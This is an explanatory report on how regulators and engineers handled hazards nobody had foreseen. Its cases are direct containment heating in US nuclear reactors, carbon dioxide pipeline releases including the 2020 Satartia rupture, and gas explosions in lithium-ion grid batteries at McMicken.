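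In 1988 the NRC asked utilities to examine each plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. It acknowledged the large uncertainty about direct containment heating, but advised against major modifications until research was complete and it had reached general conclusions about containment. Utilities also did not need to analyse the heating extensively, because nobody understood it well enough.

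This advice was defensible. A utility that strengthened its building or rearranged its reactor cavity might have spent heavily on the wrong change. NRC policy since 1985 had also required no further action on severe accidents at operating plants unless significant new safety information emerged. But the NRC let the reactors run without the kind of interim measure that its predecessor had imposed in 1971 because of doubts about the emergency cooling. A conceivable cheaper precaution was for operators to deliberately lower the reactor's pressure before the vessel failed, and the NRC published a study of this strategy in 1990.

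The advice also rested on the assumption that research would settle the question. In 1989, a year after sending the letter, the NRC's staff did not think this likely, because several years of study had only increased their concern. Early experiments in the United States and Britain had shown the basic behaviour of ejected melt, but engineers could not readily apply the results to a full-size plant.

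### Making small experiments resemble a large plant

Before starting new tests, the NRC had a group of specialists work out a scaling method. A model at one-tenth scale has one-thousandth of the plant's volume. If the droplets of molten fuel fly at the same speed in both, they cross the model in a tenth of the time and have less time to heat the gas. Experimenters could correct for this, but doing so might distort how the droplets strike and stick to walls.

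No small model could reproduce everything at once, so the researchers chose to reproduce the movement of debris into the main part of the building, even if this made the heating less exact. They ran matched experiments at different sizes to see how much this compromise mattered.

| Laboratory | Length scale | Plant modelled | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 1/40 | Zion | 0.7 to 0.8 kg of thermite, or 1.1 kg of a uranium oxide mixture |
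| Sandia | 1/10 | Zion | 43 kg of thermite |
| Sandia | about 1/6 | Surry | 158 kg of thermite |
| Purdue | 1/10 | Zion | water and Wood's metal, an alloy that melts at low temperature |

The thermite was a mixture of iron oxide, aluminium and chromium that burns into very hot molten metal and oxide. This melt is less dense than molten reactor fuel, so the researchers matched its energy to the volume of the building, which made its volume about 48 per cent too large. High-pressure steam drove the melt through a hole a few centimetres wide into a model with scaled steam generators, pumps, walls and floors.

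Sandia's researchers planned the Zion tests so that each built on the last. They began with a nitrogen atmosphere, in which hydrogen could form but not burn, to measure how much hydrogen the metal produced. Next they let air in so that the hydrogen would burn, and later they added hydrogen before the test began, since some would already be present in a real accident. In another test, they half filled the reactor cavity with water.

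Instruments could not follow the details inside a spray of burning metal. Researchers at Purdue therefore used cooler liquids, which they could film at high speed, to study how the jet broke up, how the gas carried droplets away and where they landed.

The tests were useful beyond the NRC's programme. In *MAAP4 Prediction of the DCH Integral Effects Tests*, for example, Luangdilok and Henry checked another accident code, MAAP4, against tests at all three sizes.

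### Why most of the heat stayed out of the air

In the Zion and Surry models, only about 9 per cent of the debris reached the dome, the large open space at the top of the building. Debris leaving the reactor cavity passed through rooms around the steam generators, where most of it hit walls, floors or equipment and stayed. At Zion these lower rooms contain about 15 per cent of the building's volume, so debris that stays there has comparatively little air to heat.

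The melt also left the cavity before most of the steam had left the vessel. Researchers described this with a coherence ratio:

R = time to sweep the melt out of the cavity ÷ time for the steam to escape from the vessel

If R is one-fifth, for instance, most of the steam arrives after the melt has gone. This limits the heating, because the late steam cannot carry heat from the melt into the rest of the building or react with the metal to make hydrogen.

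Thadani credits these two effects, which appeared repeatedly in the tests, with resolving the issue. The evidence for trapping is easier to apply to real plants, because inspecting a building's layout shows what stands between the reactor cavity and the dome. In the Purdue tests, which also supported trapping, only 3 to 5 per cent of the material reached the dome. The higher figure at Sandia and Argonne may have arisen because the exit passage in the models was 2.7 times too long.

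### Setting the load against the strength

The researchers still had to turn these findings into a decision about each plant. They did not know exactly how much fuel would melt, how high the pressure would go, or at what pressure a given building would fail. They therefore used one probability distribution for the peak pressure, or load, and another for the building's strength. The second was a fragility curve, which shows the probability that the building will have failed by the time the pressure reaches a given level.

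The chance of failure depends on how far the two overlap:

P(failure) = ∫ f(p) F(p) dp

Here f(p) is the probability density of a peak pressure p, and F(p) is the probability that the building fails at or below p. The result is a conditional containment failure probability, because it applies only if the core has melted and the vessel has failed under pressure.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the pressure peaks at 0.4 megapascals in 70 per cent of cases, 0.6 in 29 per cent and 0.8 in 1 per cent. If the building's chances of failing at those pressures are 0, 1 and 20 per cent, the total is

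0.70 × 0 + 0.29 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 0.005

or one failure in 200 such accidents. For the real plants a computer drew 10,000 samples for each of four accident scenarios.

The NRC considered the issue resolved for a plant if the probability was 0.1 or lower. The researchers had detailed data only for Zion and Surry, so they applied a stricter screening level of 0.01 to the other plants. A plant that exceeded this level would need a closer analysis of the load, or of the chance that the reactor would still be under pressure when the vessel failed.

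Thirteen outside experts had reviewed the Zion study, and their criticism led the researchers to define new scenarios before extending the method. All 41 Westinghouse reactors with ordinary large containments, or similar ones kept below atmospheric pressure, then passed at the stricter level. For the worst scenario, the table compares the pressure that the accident has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding with the pressure at which the building has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

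| Plant | High estimate of load (MPa) | Low estimate of strength (MPa) | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zion | 0.49 | 0.77 | no overlap |
| Surry | 0.57 | 0.66 | no overlap |
| Seabrook | 0.57 | 1.23 | no overlap |
| H. B. Robinson | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.004 |

H. B. Robinson, in South Carolina, had the weakest building in the group and a fairly direct route from the reactor cavity to the dome. About 62 per cent of the scattered debris there would reach the dome, compared with 13 per cent at Zion. When the researchers lowered every building's strength by 0.1 megapascals to test the result, Robinson's failure probability rose to 0.028, while no other plant's exceeded 0.003.

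Surprisingly, the calculation also gave a higher average final pressure in the scenarios where the building's cooling fans worked. The fans condense steam, which lowers the pressure before the vessel fails, but hydrogen burns more readily in air with little steam in it.

These figures look more precise than the evidence behind them. Utilities had supplied the fragility curves, which varied in quality. Some utilities had analysed every way their building might fail, while others had borrowed or shifted another plant's curve. Salomon Levy, one of the reviewers, agreed that the heating was a small threat to these plants and called the result significant, but asked where the 0.1 criterion had come from. Other NRC publications had proposed 0.1 for all causes of early containment failure together, so using it for one cause alone was more lenient.

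Levy also found no quantitative evidence that 0.01 left enough room for the uncertainty of applying data from Zion and Surry to other buildings. The experiments covered only two shapes of reactor cavity. The researchers also assumed that 5 per cent of the debris would get through the lower rooms to the dome, although the tests had shown about 9 per cent. They had reasons for the lower figure, such as equipment that the models left out. The choice also seemed to matter little, because when they increased the fraction reaching the dome at Robinson by 30 per cent, the high estimate of the load rose by only 3 per cent.

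### Calvert Cliffs and Maine Yankee

Some reactors from other manufacturers had worse results. *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for Combustion Engineering Plants* (1998), by Allen, Dobbe and colleagues, extended the work to reactors by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. The layout of some of these plants would trap less debris, and in some the air would contain more hydrogen. Thadani gives failure probabilities of 0.15 for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and 0.21 for Maine Yankee, both above the NRC's criterion.

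The NRC closed the issue for these two plants by considering whether the reactor would still be under pressure when its vessel failed. As a core overheats, hot gas circulates through the hot leg, the large pipe that normally carries hot water to the steam generator. The heat weakens the pipe, which can burst before the vessel does. Steam then escapes into the building, leaving little pressure to eject the melt.

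The NRC estimated that in about nine out of ten accidents that began at high pressure, the pressure would drop in this way before the vessel failed. The chance of containment failure in such an accident is therefore about

Calvert Cliffs: 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015

Maine Yankee: 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021

which is comfortably below 0.1. The factor does not need to be exact. Maine Yankee would miss the criterion only if the vessel failed under pressure in nearly half of these accidents (0.1 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48), and Calvert Cliffs only if it did so in two-thirds.

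Operators could change those odds, however. Computer calculations for four plants, including Calvert Cliffs, showed the hot leg or a connected pipe failing well before the vessel if nobody intervened. But operators who regained power would try to pump water back into the vessel, which could cool the pipe enough to keep it from failing while the core went on melting. At Three Mile Island, water cooled the vessel and helped prevent its failure, although the margin seems to have been small. An estimate of the factor for a particular plant therefore has to include what its operators would do, which is harder to calculate than the strength of a hot pipe.

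### The plants with ice

Pilch, Bergeron and Gregory (2000) studied another group that did not fit the general result: the ten American reactors, at five sites, that have ice condensers. These are large beds of ice inside the containment that condense steam after a pipe breaks. Because the ice keeps the pressure down, the designers could make the buildings smaller and weaker. Hydrogen is more dangerous in a small building, so these plants have igniters that burn it before much can collect.

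The igniters need AC power, which a plant loses in a station blackout, when both its outside supply and its emergency generators fail. The blackout also stops the pumps that cool the core. It can therefore cause the meltdown that produces the hydrogen and disable the igniters meant to burn it safely, a clear example of common-cause failure.

Hydrogen burning during a blackout proved a larger threat to these buildings than direct containment heating. The chance of early containment failure after a core melt, averaged over all accidents that began at full power from faults inside the plant, was between 0.4 and 6 per cent, except at McGuire in North Carolina. There it was about 14 per cent, because a blackout was more likely. Thadani described the results as consistent with a general goal of 10 per cent, although McGuire's figure was above that. The chance of failure in a blackout can also be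 much higher than the average over all accidents.

The NRC did not order changes in 2000. Thadani's June memorandum, *DCH Issue Resolution for Ice Condenser Plants* (2000), referred the problem to a review of the NRC's hydrogen rule that was already under way. The review would consider additional measures if one type of accident made up a significant share, such as 10 per cent, of the guideline for large early releases of radioactivity, set at one per 100,000 reactor-years. Plants would then have to show that blackouts of this kind happened less than once in a million reactor-years, or find some other solution, before the NRC could rule out requiring alternative power for the igniters.

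In *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Potential Improvements for Ice Condenser Containments*, Williams and Gregory had already modelled several possible solutions for the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, including backup power for the igniters. After 2000 the NRC treated the igniters as a separate safety question, Generic Issue 189, and the plants' owners eventually committed to providing backup power. The research thus led to a practical improvement, although for a different accident pathway from the one that had prompted it.

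### David Williams's objections

David Williams, the most persistent critic of the load calculations, had worked on the problem for years. He had helped to test CONTAIN, a detailed computer code on which the NRC had spent more than $1 million to model direct containment heating. The NRC's final assessments mostly used a simpler program, the two-cell equilibrium model. It treats the building as two spaces, the lower rooms and the dome, and calculates how much each would heat up.

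Williams, Griffith and colleagues, in *CONTAIN code analyses of direct containment heating (DCH) experiments* (1995), found that CONTAIN's results generally agreed with the pressures and amounts of hydrogen in the tests. But the explanation differed from that of the simpler model, which left out continued reactions between steam and debris that had already landed on surfaces. In CONTAIN, these reactions produced more hydrogen. They are a difficulty for the argument about the coherence ratio, because melt that has stopped flying may still react with steam that arrives later.

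CONTAIN also included pressure-lowering effects that the simpler model omitted, such as heat passing into the walls and hydrogen staying in rooms that had run out of oxygen. In the experiments, these effects roughly balanced the extra hydrogen, but Pilch, Allen and Klamerus acknowledged that this might not always happen. The simpler model could therefore match the tests partly because its errors cancelled, which they might not do in a real plant.

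In March 1997 Williams sent a 130-page critique to a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to Rossi (2000), in *Concerns of Dr. David C. Williams on the NRC's Resolution*, Williams complained that the outside reviewers had not seen the conflicting CONTAIN results and that the method did not allow for errors in the load model itself. Williams also believed the NRC had refused to publish a report on CONTAIN mainly because it contradicted the official assumptions.

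The NRC first replied in February 1999 with a table of answers by Wayne Hodges. Williams objected that Hodges had directed the division responsible for much of the work. Charles Rossi, who had not been involved, then reviewed the dispute. Rossi found no basis for the claim about the unpublished report, which the NRC said it had not published because of the cost. He did not try to establish what the outside reviewers had seen.

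Rossi also gave a general reply to the technical objections instead of answering each one. Experts had reviewed the method thoroughly, Rossi said, and the simpler model had done well against tests at several sizes. The two models need not agree, because both were somewhat conservative. The simpler one was also faster, depended less on the user's choices and was easier to run thousands of times. Rossi concluded that further work was not worth its cost because it was unlikely to reveal a problem serious enough to justify new requirements.

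This defended the decision to stop but did not show that Williams was wrong. The decision followed the NRC's published 1992 research plan, which allowed work to end once reducing uncertainty further would no longer change a regulatory decision. The NRC acknowledged in the plan that deciding when this point had been reached required a subjective judgement.

The published inputs support Williams's criticism that an allowance for error was missing. The computer program had a setting for uncertainty in the model's predicted pressure rise, and the researchers set its standard deviation to 0.1 per cent for every plant, which is practically zero. The quoted failure probabilities therefore reflect uncertainty about the accident and the building, but hardly any about the model.

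The missing uncertainty matters only if it could push a plant over the limit. A rough check is to compare the average predicted pressure, in the scenario with working fans and a half-pressurised reactor, with the pressure at which each building has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The model would have to understate the pressure rise by a factor of about 3 at Zion, 2 at Surry and 1.5 at H. B. Robinson before the failure probability approached 0.1. For Surry, CONTAIN gave similar or lower pressures than the simpler model from the same starting conditions. On that evidence, Williams's objections do not overturn the conclusion for most plants, but they leave much less confidence in failure probabilities as small as 0.001.

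The conclusion is weaker if the melt contains a lot of metal. In the early 1990s the NRC's specialists thought that metal could make up 30 to 70 per cent of the melt at Surry. The final assessments assumed that the melt was mostly oxide, with zirconium equal to only 2.9 per cent of the mass of uranium oxide. With so little metal to react, the amount of steam that reaches it makes little difference, so the dispute between the models matters less.

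The lower figure came from newer calculations of how a core melts, which also suggested that in accidents with more molten metal, the reactor would lose pressure before the vessel failed. But reviewers of the computer code used for these calculations had found that its models of the later stages of melting were often inadequate, as were the data behind them. Pilch, Allen and Klamerus themselves recommended more study, perhaps with CONTAIN, if metal-rich melts ever had to be considered.

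The NRC did not reconvene its reviewers to examine the conflict. In June 2000, it released Williams's critique and the unpublished report on CONTAIN as part of *Your Letter to Dr. Charles E. Rossi dated August 7, 1999* (2000). It formally closed the issue three months later.

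## Carbon dioxide releases from carbon-capture pipelines

Engineers working on carbon capture recognised a new accident pathway while large systems were still being planned, whereas the NRC studied ejected melt in reactors that were already running. Carbon capture separates carbon dioxide from the fuel or exhaust of power stations and factories. Operators then send the gas, often by pipeline, for storage deep underground. Oil companies in North America already piped carbon dioxide to old oilfields to help bring up the remaining oil, but these pipelines were often in remote places.

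### From a burst pipe to a cloud on low ground

Pipeline operators usually compress carbon dioxide to more than 73 times atmospheric pressure. It then behaves much like a liquid, so a pipe can carry more of it. If the pipe breaks, the fluid expands, becomes very cold and turns into a mixture of liquid and vapour. Once its pressure falls to about five atmospheres, the liquid can no longer exist, and some of it freezes into dry ice, which later turns directly into gas.

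Carbon dioxide is about one and a half times as dense as air, and denser still when cold, so it flows downhill and collects in hollows. It has no smell, so people may not notice it. It displaces oxygen, and people who breathe it may develop a headache, become confused and eventually suffocate. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health considers air containing 4 per cent carbon dioxide immediately dangerous to life and health.

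Pubs, breweries and food factories have long dealt with this hazard on a small scale. A rough calculation shows what larger quantities do. A kilogram of carbon dioxide gas fills about half a cubic metre, so the volume of air that a leak could bring to the 4 per cent level is

volume = mass ÷ 1.98 kg/m³ ÷ 0.04

For a 25-kilogram cylinder, this is about 320 cubic metres, or one large cellar. For 1,000 tonnes, it is 12.6 million cubic metres, enough to cover 1.3 square kilometres to a depth of 10 metres. A real cloud is uneven and the wind thins it, but a 1,000-tonne leak could clearly reach people unconnected with the pipeline. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reached the same conclusion in a 2011 study. HSE's *Consultative Document* summarises the study as finding that a leak from existing equipment might harm people nearby, but one from a carbon-capture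 system could affect a much larger area.

### What BP and the regulator found missing

In the mid-2000s BP planned to remove the carbon from natural gas at Peterhead power station in Scotland and inject it, as carbon dioxide, into the Miller oilfield under the North Sea. BP's early studies of possible leaks assumed that the carbon dioxide would be an ordinary gas from the moment it escaped. According to *Hazards from High Pressure Carbon Dioxide Releases During Carbon Dioxide Sequestration Processes* (Connolly and Cusco, 2007), both BP and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognised that little or no data supported this assumption. HSE had found a similar weakness in a 2003 study for the British government.

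The assumption mattered because a dispersion model, which predicts where a cloud will go, relies on a description of what comes out of the hole, called the source term. This includes the temperature, speed and rate of the release, and how much of it is solid, liquid or gas. None of the models then available accounted for dry ice forming and turning back into gas. Dry ice that settles near the break gives off its gas later, and colder gas stays closer to the ground, so leaving out dry ice could distort predictions of the cloud's timing and reach.

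British offshore installations had little experience with carbon dioxide. Connolly and Cusco estimated their combined total at probably under 100 years, compared with about 10,000 years for oil and gas. Even 100 years without a major release would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such releases happened less often than about once every 33 years per installation.

Engineers also could not rely on failure rates from oil and gas equipment, because highly compressed carbon dioxide makes rubber seals swell, and gas absorbed by a seal can tear it apart when the pressure drops. A leak could also damage the equipment needed to control it. The cold might freeze the emergency valves that release pressure from the plant and make ordinary steel brittle, while dry ice mixed with sand could wear through neighbouring pipes. The processing equipment on the Miller platform was made of a steel that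 tolerates cold, because the oilfield's gas contained about 20 per cent carbon dioxide, but other sites would not necessarily have such steel.

BP's engineers and HSE's specialists met regularly to compare findings. They had recognised the pathway through analysis, as Epler had with failed shutdowns, but in this case the company and the regulator agreed that the evidence was inadequate.

### The comparison with natural gas

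British law puts extra duties on pipelines that carry a "dangerous fluid", and carbon dioxide was not listed as one. In 2008 HSE's researchers suggested that it should be, based on how far a release could spread and how much ground it could cover. They had not yet considered how likely such a release was to harm anyone.

HSE's *Comparison of risks from carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines* used a commercial program, PHAST, to model how carbon dioxide would spread and one of HSE's own programs to calculate the risk at different distances. It then used another HSE program to calculate the risk from natural gas with similar inputs. According to HSE's *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines*, the two kinds of pipeline posed a similar level of risk.

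This result was useful for deciding which rules should apply, but accidents involving the two gases differ even when the risk is similar. Natural gas is lighter than air and does most of its harm if it ignites. Carbon dioxide needs no spark to do harm and may travel along a valley, so emergency plans for one do not suit the other. The comparison also depended on modelling the release, which Connolly and Cusco thought unreliable.

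HSE advised designers to consider giving carbon dioxide the same hazard category as high-pressure natural gas, although the law did not yet require it. British employers also had a general duty to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE relied on this advice and the general duty as interim measures for well over a decade. Doing so put few people at risk, because no British carbon-capture pipeline was operating.

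### Adding missing scenarios to the accident diagram

Carbon capture was also a test case for DyPASI (Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification), the method designed to identify known but overlooked accidents like those at Toulouse and Buncefield. Paltrinieri (2012), in *Development of Advanced Tools and Methods for the Assessment and Management*, chose carbon capture because a technology with little operating history may have hazards that nobody identifies until the first accident.

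DyPASI builds on an existing diagram called a bow-tie, which has one event, such as a burst pipe, in the middle, a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right. The hazards described by Connolly and Cusco can illustrate the method, though Paltrinieri's own diagrams covered whole capture plants.

The analyst begins with an ordinary bow-tie diagram of the pipeline. Since carbon dioxide does not burn and is only mildly toxic, the diagram might show it dispersing harmlessly after the pipe bursts. The analyst then reviews the substance's dangerous properties and searches for early warnings in technical studies, public complaints, and reports of past accidents and near misses. The search should turn up the gas's density, and the intense cooling and dry ice that occur when it is released.

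Next, the analyst turns each warning into a chain of causes and effects and adds it to the diagram. In one new branch, the burst pipe might release a cold, heavy cloud that flows to low ground where people live and suffocates them. In another, the burst pipe might chill steel and cause a second pipe to fail. Lastly, the analyst looks for safeguards that could interrupt each branch. A valve that closes quickly would limit both accidents. Routing the pipe away from the valley or warning its residents would help only with the first.

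Paltrinieri found that DyPASI produced a more complete and up-to-date list of carbon-capture hazards than a conventional method did. Paltrinieri also applied a "top-down" method to the same installations, to see them from another perspective and learn which conditions suited each method. The comparison was worth making because DyPASI relies on early warnings, so it can find only hazards that have left some trace.

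For accidents without precedent, Paltrinieri recommended combining DyPASI with indicators of weakness in how an organisation manages risk. One set of indicators, REWI (Resilience-based Early Warning Indicators), covered these underlying causes better than the two alternatives when applied to the Buncefield depot. This advice applied to the most serious carbon dioxide accident of the following decade, in which the operator had many of the relevant facts but did little with them.

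### Experiments on large releases

HSE ran laboratory and field experiments through its laboratory at Buxton in Derbyshire to get the measurements needed for better release models. The money came mostly from HSE's own budget and from industry. Researchers at Buxton also evaluated complex dispersion models for releases of highly compressed carbon dioxide and developed tools for assessing the risks of pipelines.

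The European project CO2PIPEHAZ modelled the mixture of gas and liquid that escapes from a broken pipe and the cloud it forms. The researchers tested the models against data from a purpose-built pipeline rupture facility in China, according to *Towards safer carbon capture and storage*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

The main change was that engineers no longer had to treat the release as ordinary gas. In its pipeline guidance, HSE now tells designers to use models of the escaping flow validated by experiment for carbon dioxide. It suggests computational fluid dynamics may be justified where a pipeline passes through a populated area. This method divides the space around a leak into many small cells and calculates the flow through each, so it can represent hills and buildings.

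CORDIS concluded that the project's results would allow the technology to be used safely. But HSE's guidance *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage*, updated in April 2026, still lists gaps in knowledge about how the compressed fluid behaves when pressure drops suddenly and how clouds spread along the ground.

### The rupture at Satartia

On the evening of 22 February 2020, a 24-inch carbon dioxide pipeline burst on a hillside about a mile from the village of Satartia, Mississippi. It belonged to the oil company Denbury and supplied oilfields from a natural underground source, so it was not part of a carbon-capture project. But it was operating at about 97 times atmospheric pressure, as a capture pipeline might.

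The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), traced the break to a landslide. In two months, 17 to 23 inches of rain had fallen on nearby cities, 7 to 14 inches more than usual. The wet soil slid and pulled on the pipe until a weld joining two sections gave way. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2022) adds that the weld may have leaked slightly first, which would have cooled the steel and made it brittle. Laboratory tests found no defect in the weld that would explain the break.

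The escaping fluid dug a crater about 40 feet deep and covered the area with ice. The gas first ran down the eastern slope and filled the crater. There was little wind to disperse it, and as more escaped, it spilled over the crest of the hill and flowed west into the valley where Satartia lies.

Denbury's control room staff noticed the falling pressure within a minute and sent commands to close the valves seven minutes later. None of them called the local emergency services, who first learned of the release from a caller reporting a "foul smell and green fog across the highway". Responders suspected chlorine from a nearby water well. Someone then reported a loud roar, which suggested a pipeline. At 7.30 pm, 24 minutes after the rupture, responders obtained a National Weather Service forecast that showed the gas heading for Satartia, and they ordered an evacuation. They contacted Denbury themselves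 about 40 minutes after the rupture.

About 200 people had to leave or stay out of the area, including all of Satartia's roughly 50 residents. Forty-five went to hospital, and nobody died. Rescuers brought out people who had collapsed in a vehicle. Cars in and near the cloud had engine trouble, which made it harder to escape. A woman in the house closest to the break fainted when she went to look at the cloud, but regained consciousness and escaped with her partner.

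PHMSA's report lists no injuries, a poor description of an accident in which several people lost consciousness. Denbury said that only one person had been admitted to hospital, for an unrelated reason, but its update two days after the rupture had mentioned two people still there.

Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people breathed, because monitoring began more than three hours after the rupture. By then the outdoor level was below 0.5 per cent, the American limit for an eight-hour working day, but one indoor reading was still 2.8 per cent. People might get less warning of a leak of captured carbon dioxide, because the smell that alerted residents probably came from hydrogen sulphide in the natural source of the gas, although the monitors did not detect any.

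Denbury took months to settle on a figure for the size of the release, reporting first 222 barrels, then 21,873, and finally 31,405. Based on its dimensions, the section of pipe between the two nearest valves holds about 26,000 barrels. A larger release is plausible because one of those valves did not close completely until 10.25 pm. PHMSA thinks even Denbury's final figure is probably too low.

### Why the warning did not reach the operator

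In 2011 Denbury had paid another company to model how far a release might spread. The results were used to draw a zone on either side of the pipeline. Satartia was outside it, so Denbury did not classify that section of pipe as one that could affect a populated area. Denbury left the village out of its public information programme and held no drills with local responders, whose emergency plans did not cover such an accident.

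One mistaken map disabled all of these seemingly separate safeguards, a common-cause failure in planning rather than equipment. Local responders coped partly because they had practised for a railway accident three months earlier, in an exercise that did not involve Denbury.

Much of the knowledge needed to foresee the accident already existed, some of it inside the company.

| What people knew before the rupture | Who knew it | What Denbury did |
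|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide collects in low places | Specialists, including Connolly and Cusco in 2007 | Relied on a zone that left out a village in the valley |
| The ground along the pipeline moved two or three times a year | Denbury's staff | Named the hazard in its plans, with no method for assessing it |
| Strain along the pipe could break a weld | Denbury, after a rupture in 2018 | Changed its procedure for refilling the pipeline |

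The 2018 rupture happened because cold carbon dioxide made the pipe shrink. Denbury dealt with that cause but did not protect the pipe against similar strain from moving ground. Its aerial patrols regularly flew over the route but did not notice a hazard where the pipe later broke.

PHMSA did not establish why the 2011 model fell short. A later reconstruction, *Consequence Analysis of the Satartia Carbon Dioxide Release* (2025), in a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, points to the steep terrain, which it found had channelled the gas into the village and onto the roads. Simple models that assume flat ground significantly underestimate people's exposure to the gas in such places. The article recommends considering the terrain when choosing a pipeline route, especially above a community, and avoiding unstable ground where possible.

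The reconstruction was made after the accident, when the gas's path was known. But even without an advanced model, an operator could have seen that a heavy gas released on a hill might flow into the valley below. Denbury had modelled a release, as US rules required. The British research was mainly about future capture projects, and American pipelines had mostly served remote oilfields. That may explain why nobody checked the old zone against the newer findings, but it does not excuse ignoring landslides that Denbury's own staff dealt with every year.

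### Rules after Satartia

Denbury's pipeline stayed shut for eight months. PHMSA reviewed the repair and restart plans, and the company reinforced the soil beside the road. Other American carbon dioxide pipelines, which now total about 5,000 miles, kept operating.

In May 2022 PHMSA (2022) proposed a penalty of $3,866,734 for Denbury and began work on stricter standards for carbon dioxide pipelines. It also sought new research and reminded all pipeline operators to guard against landslides. The reminder was an interim measure and added no new legal duty. In April 2024 another carbon dioxide pipeline leaked near Sulphur, Louisiana.

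PHMSA announced its proposed rule on 15 January 2025. According to Jones Day's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Rule Seeking to Impose Enhanced Safety and Operational Requirements* (2025), the proposal contained 18 changes and would have covered pipelines carrying carbon dioxide in any form, including as an ordinary gas, for which there were no federal standards. On 20 January, President Trump took office and ordered agencies to withdraw rules they had sent for publication but which had not yet been published. A federal pipeline official told WWNO (2025), a public radio station in New Orleans, that the proposal had been withdrawn because of this order. The withdrawal was part of a general freeze and did not result from any new finding about the danger.

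In September 2025 a US House committee rejected an attempt to strip the carbon dioxide provisions from a pipeline safety bill (Portuondo, 2025, *Panel clears PHMSA bill with provisions for CO2, hydrogen pipelines*). The Senate unanimously passed its own bill, which would authorise new studies and standards for carbon dioxide pipelines, on 29 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pipeline Safety Programs Reauthorization Passed by Senate*). A second House committee approved another version on 21 July, clearing the way for negotiations between the two chambers (Picon, 2026, *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill*). By then, more than six years after the rupture, the stricter American standards still existed only in bills and a withdrawn proposal.

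Britain acted before its first carbon-capture pipelines opened. In 2025 HSE proposed to class carbon dioxide as a dangerous fluid in these pipelines, whether they carry it as a gas, as a liquid or in highly compressed form, and cited Satartia as an example of what could happen. HSE (2026) reports that 40 respondents agreed and fewer than ten disagreed. Nine respondents wanted the requirement for emergency shutdown valves to depend on the risk instead of a fixed pipe diameter. HSE had estimated that preparing the main safety document for a pipeline would cost about £28,000. It raised the estimate by a quarter after some respondents called it too low, although four of them had suggested between £40,000 and £200,000.

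The new regulations took effect on 6 April 2026, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. Operators must notify HSE before they build or use a pipeline, explain how they will prevent major accidents, and prepare emergency procedures. Local authorities must also have emergency plans, so a community like Satartia should no longer depend entirely on the operator's map. The rules for major hazards at onshore industrial sites still do not classify carbon dioxide as a dangerous substance, and capture plants remain under general health and safety law.

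## Gas explosions in lithium-ion grid batteries

Grid batteries are large banks of lithium-ion cells, often in steel containers, that store electricity for times such as the evening, when solar output falls and demand is still high. Gas trapped inside one can explode. On 19 April 2019, a grid battery at the McMicken site in Surprise, Arizona, exploded and injured four firefighters, more than three hours after its fire suppression system had discharged as designed.

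### How a container fills with explosive gas

The hazard starts with thermal runaway, which begins when a cell produces heat faster than it can lose it, according to the *Moss Landing BESS Fire Report* (2025) from WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America. A short circuit, overcharging or physical damage can cause thermal runaway. Once the inside of the cell reaches about 180°C, the positive electrode breaks down and releases more heat, so the cell heats itself. This heat passes to the next cell and can start the same reaction there. Unless something absorbs or blocks the heat, a fault in one cell can destroy a whole rack.

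A lithium-ion cell rarely contains enough oxygen to burn everything inside it. What doesn't burn completely escapes as hydrogen, carbon monoxide and light hydrocarbons, mixed with carbon dioxide. This gas is explosive when it mixes with air in the right proportion.

The McMicken container had a suppression system that released Novec 1230, a "clean agent" that puts out flames without soaking electrical equipment. Clean agents work well on ordinary burning materials but do not stop thermal runaway, because the heat comes from reactions inside the cells that need no flame. The cells keep venting gas, which collects instead of burning off once the flames are out. Clean agents also work best in a closed space, which keeps them concentrated but traps the vented gas.

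One rack can produce enough gas to matter. McMicken stored about 2,000 kilowatt-hours in 27 racks, or 74 kilowatt-hours in each. Suppose, for illustration, that the cells give off half a litre of gas per watt-hour and the container holds 100 cubic metres of air. One rack then yields

74,000 Wh × 0.5 litres/Wh = 37,000 litres, or 37 cubic metres

and if none leaks out, the gas makes up 37 ÷ 137, or 27 per cent, of the mixture. If the mixture can explode at 10 per cent, a third of the rack would be enough. Very high concentrations are not safe either. A mixture with too little oxygen to explode can become explosive when someone opens a door and lets in air.

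### Three hours at McMicken

The battery's data log provides most of what is known about the first minutes. The times below are from an investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for LG Chem, the South Korean company that made the cells.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:54:30 | The voltage of one pair of cells in rack 15 starts to drop |
| 16:55:20 | The fire alarm goes off inside the container |
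| About 16:55:50 | The suppression system discharges |
| 17:41 | The fire department receives a call to check smoke |
| 17:48 | The first crew arrives and sees smoke streaming from the container |
| About 18:28 | A hazardous materials team arrives |
| A few minutes before 20:04 | Firefighters open the door |
| 20:04 | The container explodes |

The suppression system responded within 90 seconds of the first drop in voltage, but more than 45 minutes passed between the alarm and the call to the fire department. The hazardous materials team consulted Arizona Public Service (APS), the utility that owned the battery, and a contractor, and measured temperatures and gas concentrations only outside the container. The container had no ventilation designed to remove explosive gas and no panels to relieve the pressure of an explosion. Fire had destroyed only rack 15, and the modules in the racks beside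 it still worked.

APS hired the consultancy DNV GL to investigate. DNV GL's report, published in July 2020, listed five contributing factors. A fault inside one cell started thermal runaway, the suppression system could not stop it, and nothing between the cells blocked the heat. Flammable gas then collected because it could not escape, and the emergency plan did not prepare anyone to enter safely.

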